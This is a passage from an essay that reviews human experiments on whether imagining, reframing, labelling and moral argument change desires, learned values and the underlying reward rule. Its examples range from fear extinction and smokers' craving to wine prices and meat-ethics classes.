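Participants came to choose the acquaintances with more pleasant scenes. They also liked these people more afterwards, even on a separate rating scale, and the participants whose choices shifted most tended to show the largest increase in liking.

The researchers compared five models of the choices. The best was a simple learning rule:

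Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the value of the chosen acquaintance, which starts at 0.5, and r is 1 if the participant rated the imagined scene as pleasant and 0 if not. The difference r − Q is the prediction error. With a learning rate α of 0.2, two pleasant scenes in a row would raise an acquaintance's value to 0.6 and then 0.68, and a broken bike would bring it down to about 0.54. The model then converts values into choices. If two acquaintances have values of 0.8 and 0.3, the probability of choosing the better one is

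e^(0.8β) / (e^(0.8β) + e^(0.3β))

where β measures how closely the participant's choices follow the values. With β at 5, she would choose the better one about 92 per cent of the time. This model gave the best account of 32 of the 49 participants. Activity in the ventral striatum, which responds to prediction errors when people receive real rewards, also rose and fell with the errors that the model calculated.

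Because the experimenters wrote the scenes, participants may have learned simply from reading pleasant or unpleasant sentences beside a name. Dabas and colleagues argue against this because activity in the striatum fitted a process lasting the whole eight seconds better than a brief reaction to the text. Also, for the acquaintances with mostly pleasant scenes, participants reacted more strongly to scenes that their brain activity suggested they had imagined more vividly. Imagining therefore probably contributed, but a group that read the sentences without imagining anything would have been a better check.

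As in the earlier experiment, liking didn't fall after unpleasant imaginings. Participants liked the acquaintances they had imagined in mostly neutral or unpleasant scenes about as much as before. Dabas and colleagues suggest that these scenes were too mild, that participants imagined them less vividly, or that repeated thought made everyone slightly more likeable and hid any decline. Any of these explanations could be right, but getting rid of a desire by counterconditioning requires unpleasant thoughts to make an attractive thing less attractive, and neither experiment found this effect.

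### Unlearning a fear

There is better evidence for inhibition, at least when the target is a fear. Reddan, Wager and Schiller (2018), in *Attenuating Neural Threat Expression with Imagination*, taught people to expect a shock after a particular sound. Some participants then heard the sound repeatedly without the shock, others only imagined hearing it, and a third group imagined birds and rain. The study had 68 participants, according to The Swaddle's *Imagination Can Be Used to Control Fear*. When the real sound returned, the people who had imagined it had lost their fear response about as completely as those who had heard it. The University of Colorado Boulder reported that the fear persisted in the people who had imagined birds and rain, so calming thoughts weren't enough.

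Reddan and colleagues also found that success in the imagining group was associated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, but they didn't find this in the group that heard the sound. A more recent brain-imaging study, *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex activity during extinction recall suggests successful extinction learning* (2026), also found that imagery produced extinction, though according to its discussion the effect may be weaker than with a real cue.

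Brandt's procedure requires vivid thought, but one experiment casts doubt on whether vividness is necessary. In *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, Monzel, Agren and colleagues (2025) compared 30 people with aphantasia, who can't form mental images at will, with 44 people who had ordinary imagery and 31 who had to stare at a bright screen, which disrupts imagery. Everyone saw pictures of a Christmas bauble and a banana box, one of which always came with a shock. An hour later, they thought about each object ten times without any shocks while the researchers measured how much they sweated.

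At first, thinking about the object that had been paired with shocks produced a stronger response than thinking about the other one. By the end this difference had disappeared in all three groups, and the groups didn't differ reliably in how it declined. The researchers had planned to exclude participants who hadn't learned the fear well or hadn't followed instructions, but kept them because too few people would have been left. Excluding them gave the same main result. So people can unlearn a fear by thinking about its object without seeing it in their mind's eye, but this doesn't show that vividness makes no difference to desires.

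The unlearning was also fragile. After two unannounced shocks, participants again responded more strongly to the object that had come with shocks, though the difference soon faded.

This effect can't be attributed to thought alone, because participants also got real evidence that they were safe. The researchers told them before each phase that shocks might come, and none came while they were imagining the bauble. Their expectation of shocks did fall over the course of the experiment.

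Burleigh and Greening (2023), in *Fear in the mind's eye*, used a similar mixture of imagined and real events to create a fear. Their 27 participants learned to fear things they only imagined, but the shocks were real. Real shocks may not be necessary, since *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* (2019), a review, reports that conditioning can occur even when people imagine both the cue and the unpleasant event.

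### Where the reward comes from

The people who imagined their friends at neutral places had no new contact with the friends or the places, so in that sense thought alone changed what they liked. But they didn't reason their way to the change. Imagining a friend at a bus station is no evidence that the station is pleasant, and the participants knew they were inventing the scene. They had trained themselves to like the places, much as an advertiser trains viewers to like a watch by showing it on an attractive person.

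If the learning works just as well on a meeting that never happened, then a desire that survives it, as Brandt's definition requires, hasn't been even roughly tested against the evidence. Brandt could reply that he rules out invented scenes by restricting the thinker to facts, but that restriction applies only to the material she uses.

The training also relied on existing rewards. Participants liked their friends before the experiment, and they presumably enjoyed birthday wishes and disliked broken bikes. The learning rule that fitted their choices updates the learned value Q and takes the reward r as given. An agent whose reward rule never changed could learn this way, so these experiments are evidence that imagination changes learned values, but not that it changes the reward rule.

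Something with a learned value might still become rewarding in itself. Suppose a participant who has come to like the bus station falls out with the friend she imagined there. If she still liked the station after many dull visits, neither the friend nor a leftover stored value would explain it, and the station itself might have become rewarding to her. Neither team tested this. Both took their final ratings soon after the scan, and no participants went back to the places or met the acquaintances to see whether they had become more enjoyable.

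Brandt's procedure also depends on existing rewards. Piper describes a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but isn't much worried about it now. Piper argues that if facts and logic extinguish her desire to smoke, then they alone explain why she doesn't smoke, and no desire is involved. That would follow if she had simply drawn a conclusion. But if the facts work by counterconditioning, she must already find it unpleasant to picture herself in a hospital bed. If the picture left her indifferent, calling it up every day wouldn't weaken her desire to smoke.

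## Reframing, labels and arguments in people

In *Prefrontal–striatal pathway underlies cognitive regulation of craving*, Kober, Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues (2010) had smokers do, for a few seconds at a time, roughly what Brandt wanted people to do over many sessions. They scanned the brains of 21 smokers who were looking at pictures of cigarettes and food. For some pictures the smokers thought about the immediate pleasure of consuming what they saw, and for others about the long-term harm. They rated their craving after each picture. According to Live Science's *Smokers' Brains Can Control Cravings*, the smokers reduced their cravings for cigarettes and for food by about a third.

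This is reframing, which means deliberately describing or interpreting the same outcome in another way. The smokers presumably knew throughout that cigarettes are both pleasant and dangerous. The instruction changed which of these facts they had in mind, so it changed φ, their description of the cigarette, but not their beliefs.

### Craving that follows instructions

The result has held up well. Nickel‐Grenke, Wüllhorst and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation of Craving*, repeated the experiment with 68 men who smoked at least eight cigarettes a day and had not smoked or eaten for several hours. Before the scan, each man described the pleasures and dangers of smoking and of unhealthy food, and the experimenter mentioned any medical complications the man had left out. Craving was much lower when the men thought about the long-term harm (d = 1.78). About half of the men had just held a forearm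 in iced water, falsely believing that an experimenter was monitoring them for signs of pain. These men reduced their craving as much as the others did.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the study had no condition in which the men simply looked at the pictures. Thinking about the pleasure of a cigarette may have raised their craving above its usual level. Nickel‐Grenke and colleagues note that thinking about the pleasure of the drug seemed to do this in an earlier study of cocaine users. If so, part of the difference came from stronger craving under that instruction rather than weaker craving under the other. The men could also guess which ratings the researchers expected.

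The instructions changed after at most two trials of the same type, so the experiment in effect tested whether an instruction's influence lasted once it was withdrawn. Craving was high whenever the men thought about pleasure, even when they had thought about lung disease a minute earlier. A changed description would explain this, but a changed reward rule would have kept craving low under both instructions. The analysis compared averages over the whole session, so it could have missed a small lasting change.

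Nickel‐Grenke and colleagues offered the men hypothetical choices between about €20 soon and a larger sum later. Men who discounted the later sums more steeply were no worse at reducing their craving. If the strategy worked by making the men add a distant illness to their calculation of the consequences of smoking, it should have worked less well for those who cared less about the future. Perhaps picturing the illness was unpleasant in itself, and this mattered more than how much they valued the future. But the choices involved delays of days, and a man who can't wait two weeks for money might still worry about cancer in thirty years.

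People can also reduce their response to a promised reward without thinking about its drawbacks. In *Regulating the expectation of reward via cognitive strategies*, Delgado, Gillis and Phelps (2008) showed 15 people blue and yellow squares. One colour meant they might receive $4, and the other meant they would receive nothing. Before each square, participants read an instruction to think either about what the square meant or about something calming in nature of the same colour, such as the ocean for a blue square. When they thought of something calming, they sweated less at the square that signalled money. Activity in the striatum also fell, by about d = 0.6 on the left side (calculated from the reported statistics).

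The participants knew which colour promised money and had practised the technique, so their beliefs about the money can't explain the difference. But someone who thinks about the ocean is turning her mind to something else rather than describing the $4 in a new way, and her response to the money may be smaller only because she is paying less attention to it. As in the smoking experiments, the response was larger again on trials when participants thought about what the square meant. Delgado and colleagues didn't test whether the effect transferred to new cues or new rewards.

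Both experiments concern what people expect or crave before they get anything. The smokers didn't smoke in the scanner, and Delgado and colleagues analysed responses to the squares, not to the money. Nickel‐Grenke and colleagues point out that cues can provoke craving, and lead people to take a drug, even after the drug has stopped being rewarding. So a smoker might crave a cigarette less but enjoy smoking it just as much.

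### What a brain scan can show about reward

In the smoking experiment by Kober and colleagues, craving fell most in the smokers whose ventral striatum became least active and whose dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control, became most active. The changes in the striatum statistically accounted for the whole relationship between prefrontal activity and reported craving. This fits the idea that deliberate thought reduces craving through the reward system, but these correlations can't establish causation, and activity in the striatum may not directly measure how rewarding something is.

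Even if thought reaches the reward system in this way, it may change only the expected reward V and not the reward signal r. To tell which changed, researchers would have to measure the response when the reward arrives, and even then activity in the striatum mostly follows the prediction error, r − V. Suppose a cue promises money half the time, the money is worth 1 to a participant, and she expects 0.5. When the money comes, the error is 0.5. If reframing lowers only her expectation, to 0.2, the error grows to 0.8. If it also lowers the money's worth to her, to 0.4, the error shrinks to 0.2. But if it lowers her expectation to 0.2 and the money's worth to 0.7, the error is still 0.5, so a scan could show no difference even though r had changed.

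*Cognitive Strategies Regulate Fictive, but not Reward Prediction Error Signals* (Gu, Kirk and colleagues, 2013) came closer to measuring the effects of rewards people had received. The 63 participants each made 400 investment decisions in markets based on historical prices. In half the markets, they thought of each decision as important in its own right. In the other half, they took the view of a professional trader, for whom a single gain or loss doesn't matter as long as he comes out ahead overall.

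Gu and colleagues distinguished two ways a participant could learn from an outcome. If she invests 40 per cent of her money and the price rises by 10 per cent, she gains 4 per cent, but she would have gained 10 per cent by investing everything. She can compare her gain with what she expected, which gives the usual prediction error, or with what she could have gained, which gives a "fictive error". Thinking like a trader weakened the influence of missed gains on the next investment but hardly changed the influence of ordinary prediction errors (a coefficient of 0.25, compared with 0.23 under the other instruction).

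This suggests that reframing changed how much people minded missing out, but not what they learned from money they actually won or lost. The measure was indirect, because Gu and colleagues used the size of the investment as a proxy for the gain the participant expected. The strategy also gave participants little reason to value money less, since a trader can accept a single loss and still want to make money overall.

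Staudinger, Erk and colleagues (2009) reached a different conclusion about the ventral striatum in *Cognitive reappraisal modulates expected value and prediction error encoding*. They found that reappraisal affected both expected value and prediction errors there. The two teams used different strategies and tasks, so both could be right. But a change in expected value also changes the prediction error, so the result from Staudinger's team doesn't by itself show that participants valued the money less when they received it.

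Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is even harder to interpret. Economists and neuroscientists often treat it as a measure of subjective value, and it fell when Nickel‐Grenke's smokers thought about long-term harm. But Viviani (2014), in *Neural Correlates of Emotion Regulation in the Ventral Prefrontal Cortex*, points out that focused, effortful tasks also make this region less active. Thinking about emphysema while looking at a cigarette may simply take more effort than thinking about how good it would be to smoke. (Activity in the region did follow the men's craving from picture to picture, which supports the interpretation in terms of value, but on the pictures that called for more effort the men probably also felt less craving.)

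Viviani also questions whether changing one's response to something always takes effortful control. In one experiment he describes, people unscrambled words such as "is bleak the future bright" into sentences. Healthy people chose the gloomy version only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. When they avoided it spontaneously, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more active and the regions associated with deliberate control were less active. The control regions became active when an experimenter told people to avoid the gloomy sentences.

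On Viviani's interpretation, people say the future is bright because they prefer that thought, not because they are suppressing the other one. If people usually reframe things this way, their existing preferences help determine which description they adopt. A person who calls a doughnut a lump of fat may already have wanted to resist it. Her reframing would then show what she values as well as influence what she chooses.

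A scan could provide better evidence about the reward rule if the reward came without warning, so that participants weren't expecting it. Researchers could then compare responses to the same mouthful of food under two descriptions, and give it again once participants had dropped both descriptions. They would still need to rule out differences in attention. Even a clear result would show only that some circuits responded differently, not that they contain the person's whole reward rule.

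### Training that carries over to other foods

Reframing may have more lasting effects when people practise it than when they do it for six seconds in a scanner. Boswell, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Training in cognitive strategies reduces eating and improves food choice*. People who thought about the drawbacks of unhealthy food craved it less, and those who practised doing so later made healthier choices. They also ate roughly 93 to 121 fewer calories when the researchers gave them food, and the effects extended to foods that hadn't appeared in the training.

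The transfer test is meant to show whether the effect carries over to new foods. But participants who had just learned the technique may have applied it to the new foods as well. To rule that out, a researcher would have to present the new foods while another task kept participants too busy to reframe anything. Participants could also eat less without wanting the food less. A dieter can pass over ice cream because she values it less, or because she gives its value less influence on her choice.

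*Cognitive reappraisal of food craving* (2026) reports a more direct test of transfer. Seventy-two people practised reframing the foods they craved most. Thirty-eight tried to reduce their desire to eat and 34 tried to increase it, using four techniques that included thinking about the consequences of eating and imagining that the food was disgusting or especially appetising. After one session, the group that practised reducing desire wanted both the trained and the untrained foods less, and felt less hungry.

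The other group felt hungrier after training but didn't want the foods any more than before. The researchers attribute the lack of increase in desire to regression to the mean, because participants had picked foods they craved intensely and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time. This is plausible, but it applies to both groups. If regression hid an increase in this group, it would also have exaggerated the decrease in the first group, so the first group's drop in desire probably overstates the effect of the training.

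The reported drop in hunger might also explain transfer, because a less hungry person wants most foods less, including ones she has never thought about. In the rat experiments, hunger affected behaviour as a state of the body, b, which enters the reward rule from outside. If reframing made people less hungry, it might have changed how they valued untrained foods through b, without changing R. Giving everyone the same meal and testing them again the next day would help to separate these possibilities.

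In a comparison of techniques that the researchers describe as exploratory, changing how one perceived the food worked better than thinking about consequences. Someone who imagines that a chocolate cake is mouldy knows that it is fresh, so she isn't reasoning from a fact about the cake. The result counts in favour of Piper's suspicion that repeated vivid thinking works by association, although the effect appeared during a single session and no one checked how long it lasted.

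Some evidence covers longer periods. In *Training self-regulation to promote healthy eating*, Lopez, Werner and colleagues (2025) taught some of their 360 participants to reframe food and others to manage their situation, for example by keeping biscuits out of the house. The researchers followed what participants ate for two weeks and then for up to two months. Compared with no training, both kinds of training generally increased craving for healthy food, helped people resist unhealthy food and reduced how much of it they ate, though the results only partly supported the researchers' preregistered predictions.

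Some of the effects crossed over from one type of food to the other. Training aimed at healthy food led people to resist unhealthy food more over time, and training aimed at unhealthy food led them to crave and eat more healthy food. People whose reward rule had changed might behave this way, but so might people who left the training determined to eat well, because that goal covers both types of food.

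The success of the situational strategies makes the second explanation more plausible. Keeping biscuits out of the house doesn't involve thinking of them differently, yet it had broadly similar effects. Two months of eating healthy food may also have changed what people liked. Any lasting change of taste could then have come from experience that deliberation led them to seek, as with the man who came to like unsweetened tea.

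### Smells, prices and cigarettes

Experiments on labels test reward more directly, because people judge something while smelling, tasting or smoking it. In *Cognitive modulation of olfactory processing* (2005), De Araujo, Rolls and colleagues gave 12 people a cheesy smell containing isovaleric acid, which is found in both cheese and sweat, while a screen displayed either "cheddar cheese" or "body odor". People found the smell more pleasant with the cheese label, and activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the nearby anterior cingulate correlated with their ratings.

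The label changed how pleasant people found the smell, not only how pleasant they expected it to be. But they already liked cheese more than other people's sweat. They learned from the label which of these two familiar things they were smelling, and the same rule could then have assigned the two descriptions different rewards. The ratings also moved back and forth with the labels, as they would in a withdrawal test if φ had changed. The experiment didn't include a transfer test, which would need a different smell that neither label suited.

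*Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2008) varied the stated price of wine. Twenty people in a scanner tasted three wines but believed there were five, because one was presented sometimes as a $5 wine and sometimes as a $45 wine, and another as a $10 or a $90 wine. People liked each of these two wines more at the higher price, and their medial orbitofrontal cortex was more active. The researchers found no such effect in the regions that handle basic taste.

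Some weeks later, the participants tasted the wines again without prices, and rated the two servings of each wine about equally. This was a withdrawal test over a much longer interval than in the smoking experiments, and the wine kept none of the extra pleasure the high price had given it. The participants had acquired no lasting taste for that particular wine. (The later tasting can't show whether they would have enjoyed other expensive things more, which is the question a transfer test would ask.)

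Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, found a similar effect when they gave 30 people the same wine at different stated prices. The effect may be more limited outside the scanner. At a public tasting, Werner and colleagues (2021), in *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine*, found that people enjoyed a cheap wine more when they believed it cost several times as much, but didn't enjoy an expensive wine less when they believed it was cheap. If price simply raised or lowered enjoyment, both false prices should have had an effect. Perhaps the expensive wine was good enough that people trusted their own taste.

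The drinkers might have given the rating they thought a $90 wine should get, without enjoying the wine more. The changes in brain activity make this less likely but don't rule it out, because the orbitofrontal cortex might respond to beliefs about quality as well as to pleasure.

Studies of nicotine can separate the effect of a belief about the drug from the effect of the drug itself. In *Belief about nicotine Modulates subjective craving and insula activity in Deprived smokers*, Gu, Lohrenz and colleagues (2016) gave 24 smokers cigarettes with or without nicotine and told them that the cigarette contained nicotine or that it didn't, in all four combinations. Craving fell only when the cigarette contained nicotine and the smokers believed it did.

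So neither nicotine nor the belief in having smoked it was enough to satisfy a smoker's craving. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that nicotine works by a route that thought can't affect, or with the idea that belief alone is enough. The smoker needs the drug, but his brain seems to respond to it differently depending on what he thinks he has smoked.

Gu, Lohrenz and colleagues (2015), in *Belief about Nicotine Selectively Modulates Value and Reward Prediction Error Signals*, had smokers make a series of choices in a game after smoking. If the smokers believed that their cigarette had contained no nicotine, the striatum responded much less strongly to value and to reward prediction errors. The belief changed how the brain responded to rewards from the game, which had nothing to do with nicotine.

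This may be the best evidence in this group of studies that a belief can affect the reward signal itself. If every reward in the game counted for half as much, the learned values would settle at half their usual size, and the prediction errors would also be halved. The smokers showed this kind of pattern. But the striatum might also have responded less because the belief made smokers less alert, or because a later stage of processing weakened an unchanged reward signal.

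Even if the reward signal changed, the reward rule may not have. In the salt experiment, a bodily state altered what a taste was worth without altering R. Nicotine also changes the state of the body, and a smoker's brain may estimate that state partly from what he believes he has smoked. A belief about the bodily state b would then have some of the same effect as b itself. An experimenter could test whether the change depended on the belief by telling the smokers the truth halfway through the game. If the striatum's responses soon recovered, R had probably stayed the same.

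### Knowing that the label is false

People can respond to a label even when they know it is false. In *Operation of the laws of sympathetic magic in disgust and other domains*, Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986) had people watch an experimenter pour sugar into two empty bottles. The participants then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide", and attached the labels. Afterwards they were less willing to drink sugar water made from the bottle labelled "sodium cyanide", although they knew both bottles contained the same sugar.

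Rozin, Markwith and Ross (1990) later found that people were reluctant even when the label said that the sugar was *not* sodium cyanide. Half-belief in the label can't easily explain this, since the label was true and reassuring. The word "cyanide" seems to have made people think of poison, and the "not" did little to counter that thought.

This result is a problem for the withdrawal test, because the label influenced people who never believed the sugar was poison. If someone still avoids a food after learning that a warning about it was a hoax, her reward rule may be unchanged, and the warning may still affect how she pictures the food even though she no longer believes it. Aronowitz's Masha, who plans lunch around a rule she has abandoned, is a more elaborate case of this.

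A person may be unwilling to drink something and still enjoy it as much once she drinks it. She might hesitate over the bottle labelled cyanide, take a sip, and find that it tastes exactly like sugar water. The label would then have lowered her expectation without changing the reward. Someone who did find the water unpleasant could be given sugar from an unlabelled bowl to test whether the dislike transfers. She would presumably enjoy that sugar as usual.

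Atlas, Doll and colleagues (2016) give a reason why people's reluctance might not match what they know. In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex, but not the amygdala*, they showed people one picture that might come with a shock and another that was safe, then swapped which was which several times. They told one group about the arrangement and each swap. The other group had to learn this from the shocks.

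In the group that received instructions, the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex adjusted to a swap as soon as people heard about it. The amygdala, which helps to detect threats, adjusted only as people experienced which picture came with shocks, and it did so in much the same way in both groups. A single brain can therefore contain one estimate of danger that changes with instructions and another that changes only with experience.

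Announcing a swap is a withdrawal test because it removes the grounds for the old estimates. The estimates in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex moved from one picture to the other, as a belief would, but the amygdala's estimate persisted. That persistence is not evidence that the reward rule changed, because the estimate concerned how likely a shock was, not how bad a shock is. People presumably disliked the shocks just as much whichever picture preceded them. The experiment also didn't test whether the amygdala would respond to instructions about a new picture that had never been paired with a shock.

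The division also makes it harder to say whether a person's valuation has returned to what it was. If she says she is no longer afraid of the picture, and activity in her orbitofrontal cortex matches her report but activity in her amygdala doesn't, there may be no single answer. This may not extend to rewards, where it would mean that some circuits keep responding to the sweetness of a pastry whatever its eater has read. Mistakes about threats often do more harm than mistakes about rewards, and Atlas and colleagues note that the amygdala result hadn't appeared in earlier work on instructions and rewards.

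### A class on the ethics of eating meat

An argument takes more effort to consider than a label of a few words. An experimenter can change a label every minute, whereas people who accept an argument may go on accepting it for years. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some read an article on the ethics of eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a related video. The others did the same with charitable giving.

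The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating meat from factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others.

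It isn't clear which part of the class was responsible. The video might have put students off meat by being unpleasant, or students might have copied classmates who spoke up in the discussion. The same team addressed the first possibility in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), where all the students read the article and held the discussion but only half watched footage of factory farms. Students again bought less meat afterwards, and the researchers detected no difference between those who had watched the footage and the rest. This makes it more likely that the reading and discussion mattered, although the second study had receipts for far fewer students and no group that studied another topic.

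Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2020), in *Eating to save the planet*, tested a single lecture of under an hour on how meat affects the climate and health. Students who heard it were 4.6 percentage points less likely to buy a meal with meat than students who heard an unrelated lecture. The researchers kept collecting purchase records and reported in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (2023) that the effect showed no sign of fading.

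How long the change lasted is weak evidence of whether the students' reward rule changed, because they had no reason to stop believing what they had heard. Nora would also avoid the pastry for three years if nobody told her that the label was a misprint. In a withdrawal test, researchers would persuade some of the students that the lecture had been wrong about meat and the climate, then see whether they went back to buying meat. Neither team did this. A transfer test could use a food that tastes of beef but whose production does little harm to the climate. A student who had only come to believe that beef damages the climate should like this food as much as they would have before the lecture.

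The receipts record only what students bought, and a student can buy less meat without liking it any less. If she buys a bean burrito because she thinks she ought to, she has changed what she does but not yet what she would enjoy. Some students who agreed that factory-farmed meat is unethical probably kept buying it, so moral belief and appetite don't always change together.

### When meat becomes disgusting

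Some vegetarians seem to stop liking meat. Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997), in *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, found that people who avoided meat for moral reasons were more disgusted by it than people who avoided it for health reasons. If moral conviction produced the disgust, this would be a strong candidate for a case of reasoning changing what counts as a reward. But perhaps people who are easily disgusted are drawn to moral arguments against meat and see them as justifying what they already feel.

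In *Disgust sensitivity and meat consumption*, Fessler, Arguello and colleagues (2003) used an online survey of 945 people to test whether a general tendency to feel disgust makes people moral vegetarians. If it did, moral vegetarians should be more easily disgusted than others by things unrelated to meat, but they weren't. Fessler and colleagues concluded that moral vegetarians' disgust at meat probably follows from their moral belief. The survey weakens the rival explanation that the disgust came first, but a person could have been disgusted by meat since childhood without being squeamish about anything else.

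Becker and Lawrence (2021), in *Meat disgust is negatively associated with meat intake*, followed some of their participants for six months and found that people who became more disgusted by meat also tended to eat less of it. It is unclear which change came first. Disgust might have led them to eat less meat, or they might have eaten less for other reasons and then found meat increasingly strange when they encountered it. In the second case, the disgust would have come from altered experience, and an argument would have contributed only by persuading them to eat less meat.

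The same researchers' *Disgust and distaste* (2025) reports that people who rejected vegetables mostly disliked the taste or texture, while people who rejected meat reacted more as they would to something inherently revolting. That suggests the aversion to meat depends on what people take the food to be. Someone who sees a steak as part of a dead animal has a different φ from someone who sees it as dinner, but both may apply the same old rule that eating a corpse is disgusting.

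Researchers could use meat grown from cells to test whether a vegetarian's disgust survives a change in how the meat is described. If she accepted that no animal had suffered or died for it, she would have lost the belief behind her objection. If she then ate it with pleasure, her disgust had depended on that belief. If it still revolted her, her reward rule may have changed, or she may be reacting to the look and smell of something she has thought of as a corpse for ten years, just as people may hesitate to eat sugar from a bottle marked "cyanide" even when they know it is sugar.

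The effect of the argument would be easier to separate from the effect of abstaining in people who accept the argument but haven't spent years avoiding meat, perhaps because someone else cooks for them. If one such person enjoyed her family's roast dinners less and less, compared with a sister who ate the same dinners but had never heard the argument, neither unfamiliarity with meat nor a resolution to eat less of it could explain the difference. The next step would be to serve both sisters the roast without telling them what it was.

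## Whether a goal adopted on instruction becomes a reward

People already have years of tastes and opinions about a roast dinner, so it is hard to tell what an argument has added. An abstract pattern they have never seen avoids this problem. If an experimenter tells them that the pattern is now their goal, and they then learn from getting it much as they would from winning points, the instruction must have given the pattern this effect.

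In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) used brain imaging to test whether a goal adopted on instruction becomes a reward. Participants learned by trial and error which options to choose. Good choices tended to earn points in one condition and, in the other, to produce an abstract image that the researchers had just labelled as the goal. Participants learned from the images, though less well than from points. McDougle and colleagues report that the images produced reliable reward-like signals in the brain circuits that use dopamine.

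These signals were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex had been more active while people were taking in the goal. McDougle and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex represents the goal and influences how the reward circuits respond when the image appears, but the evidence is a correlation. Also, the prediction-error signal after goal images wasn't statistically significant in the dorsomedial striatum, although a comparison across the whole brain found no difference between goals and points.

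Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, repeated the behavioural part with a task in which feedback was always accurate. In each block, participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. Before each picture, the screen showed two fractals (intricate abstract patterns), labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal". The right key produced the goal fractal, now without its label, and a wrong key produced the other one. Participants then pressed a separate key to "collect" the outcome if it was the goal. In other blocks, they worked for points in the same way.

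Ninety people chose the right key 65 per cent of the time when the fractals were new on every trial, compared with 79 per cent when they worked for points and the 33 per cent expected from guessing. So people could learn which key to press from a pattern they had first seen seconds earlier. Another 93 people kept the same two fractals throughout and did almost as well with them as with points (76 against 79 per cent).

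Failing to recognise the goal doesn't explain why people learned less from fractals than from points. They rarely made mistakes when collecting outcomes, and those who made more mistakes with fractals than with points didn't show a larger gap in learning. Working memory, which holds the information someone is using, probably matters more, since people have less to remember when the fractals stay the same. But keeping the fractals the same also made them more familiar.

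The goal fractals might also have been less rewarding than points. In the learning rule V ← V + α(r − V), people can learn less from a fractal than from a point either because the learning rate α is lower or because the reward r is smaller. If a point has r = 1 and α = 0.5, the value of the right key rises from 0 to 0.875 after three correct presses. If a fractal has the same r but α = 0.4, the value reaches 0.784 after three presses and still approaches 1 with practice. If the fractal instead has r = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the value reaches 0.7 and never exceeds 0.8.

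When the fractals changed on every trial, the best model had a lower learning rate for goals than for points. When the fractals stayed the same, separate learning rates described the remaining difference poorly, and Molinaro and Collins think the fractals produced a weaker reward signal than points did. Participants also said that getting points felt more rewarding.

### From a remembered goal to a standing rule

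In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) propose an explanation for why keeping the same goal makes learning easier. At first, a participant has to hold the goal image in working memory and compare each outcome with it, which uses capacity she also needs for learning the keys. If the goals stay the same and have something in common, she can replace the images with a short rule, such as "purple is good", which Molinaro and Collins call a compressed reward function. With practice, the rule passes into long-term memory, and she can then score outcomes with little effort.

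They compare this to learning chess. A novice may aim for particular positions, then switch to a rule such as controlling the centre, and eventually apply the rule without thinking.

Molinaro and Collins report six experiments, two of which reanalyse earlier data. In Experiment 1, 54 people did blocks with one to four pairs of goal and nongoal fractals. Even with a single pair, participants learned less well than from points (d = 0.41), and their accuracy fell as the number of pairs grew. Yet they needed to remember only one pair at a time, because the screen showed the relevant pair before each picture. They also collected outcomes just as accurately in every condition. Molinaro and Collins infer that participants were keeping the whole set of goals in mind and trying to find a rule that covered it, although the task didn't require this.

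Participants might have confused the fractals with ones from earlier trials, so Experiment 2 kept the number of goals constant and varied whether a simple rule could identify them. The outcomes were eight figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some blocks, one feature identified all the goals, such as being filled in. In others, participants needed to know all three features of a figure to tell whether it was a goal. For example, the goals might be a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. The 51 participants learned the keys better when one feature was enough (d = 0.54).

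Confusion about which figures were goals could still explain the difference in learning. When one feature marks the goals, someone can misremember either of the other two and still be right. In the harder blocks, misremembering any one feature is enough to confuse a goal with a nongoal, and participants did make more collection errors there. But Molinaro and Collins report that the difference in learning persisted when they controlled statistically for these errors, and that people with a larger difference in errors didn't reliably show a larger difference in learning. Confusion is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, though collection errors may miss some of it, since a person can be unsure about a figure and still collect it correctly.

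Reaction times provide some evidence that scoring outcomes became easier. People took 422 milliseconds on average to collect a goal in the earlier blocks of Experiment 2, and 316 milliseconds in later blocks that used the same figures. The improvement was greater when one feature marked the goals. In both experiments, people tended to learn better in the conditions where they collected goals faster, while the speed of their choices predicted little. Molinaro and Collins accept that better learning could instead be the cause of faster collection, since someone who has learned the keys expects to get the goal and is ready to collect it.

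In Experiment 5, showing some goals more often didn't improve learning, which counts against the idea that the images gained value through repetition alone. In Experiment 6, the same image could be a goal on one trial and a nongoal on another, and this made learning worse. If people scored each outcome only by its current label, earlier labels shouldn't have mattered. Perhaps the earlier valuation carried over, as the compression account implies, or perhaps people had trouble remembering which label was current.

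The two stages of the proposal affect the reward rule differently. In the formula r = R(φ(o), g), naming a fractal as the goal changes g, and the rule R can stay the same. But if "purple is good" passed into long-term memory, and the brain then scored purple things as good without consulting the current goal, purple would have become rewarding under R itself. Molinaro and Collins don't report cancelling a goal after long practice to see whether its marker still worked as a reward. They also leave open how the brain forms and stores the compressed rule.

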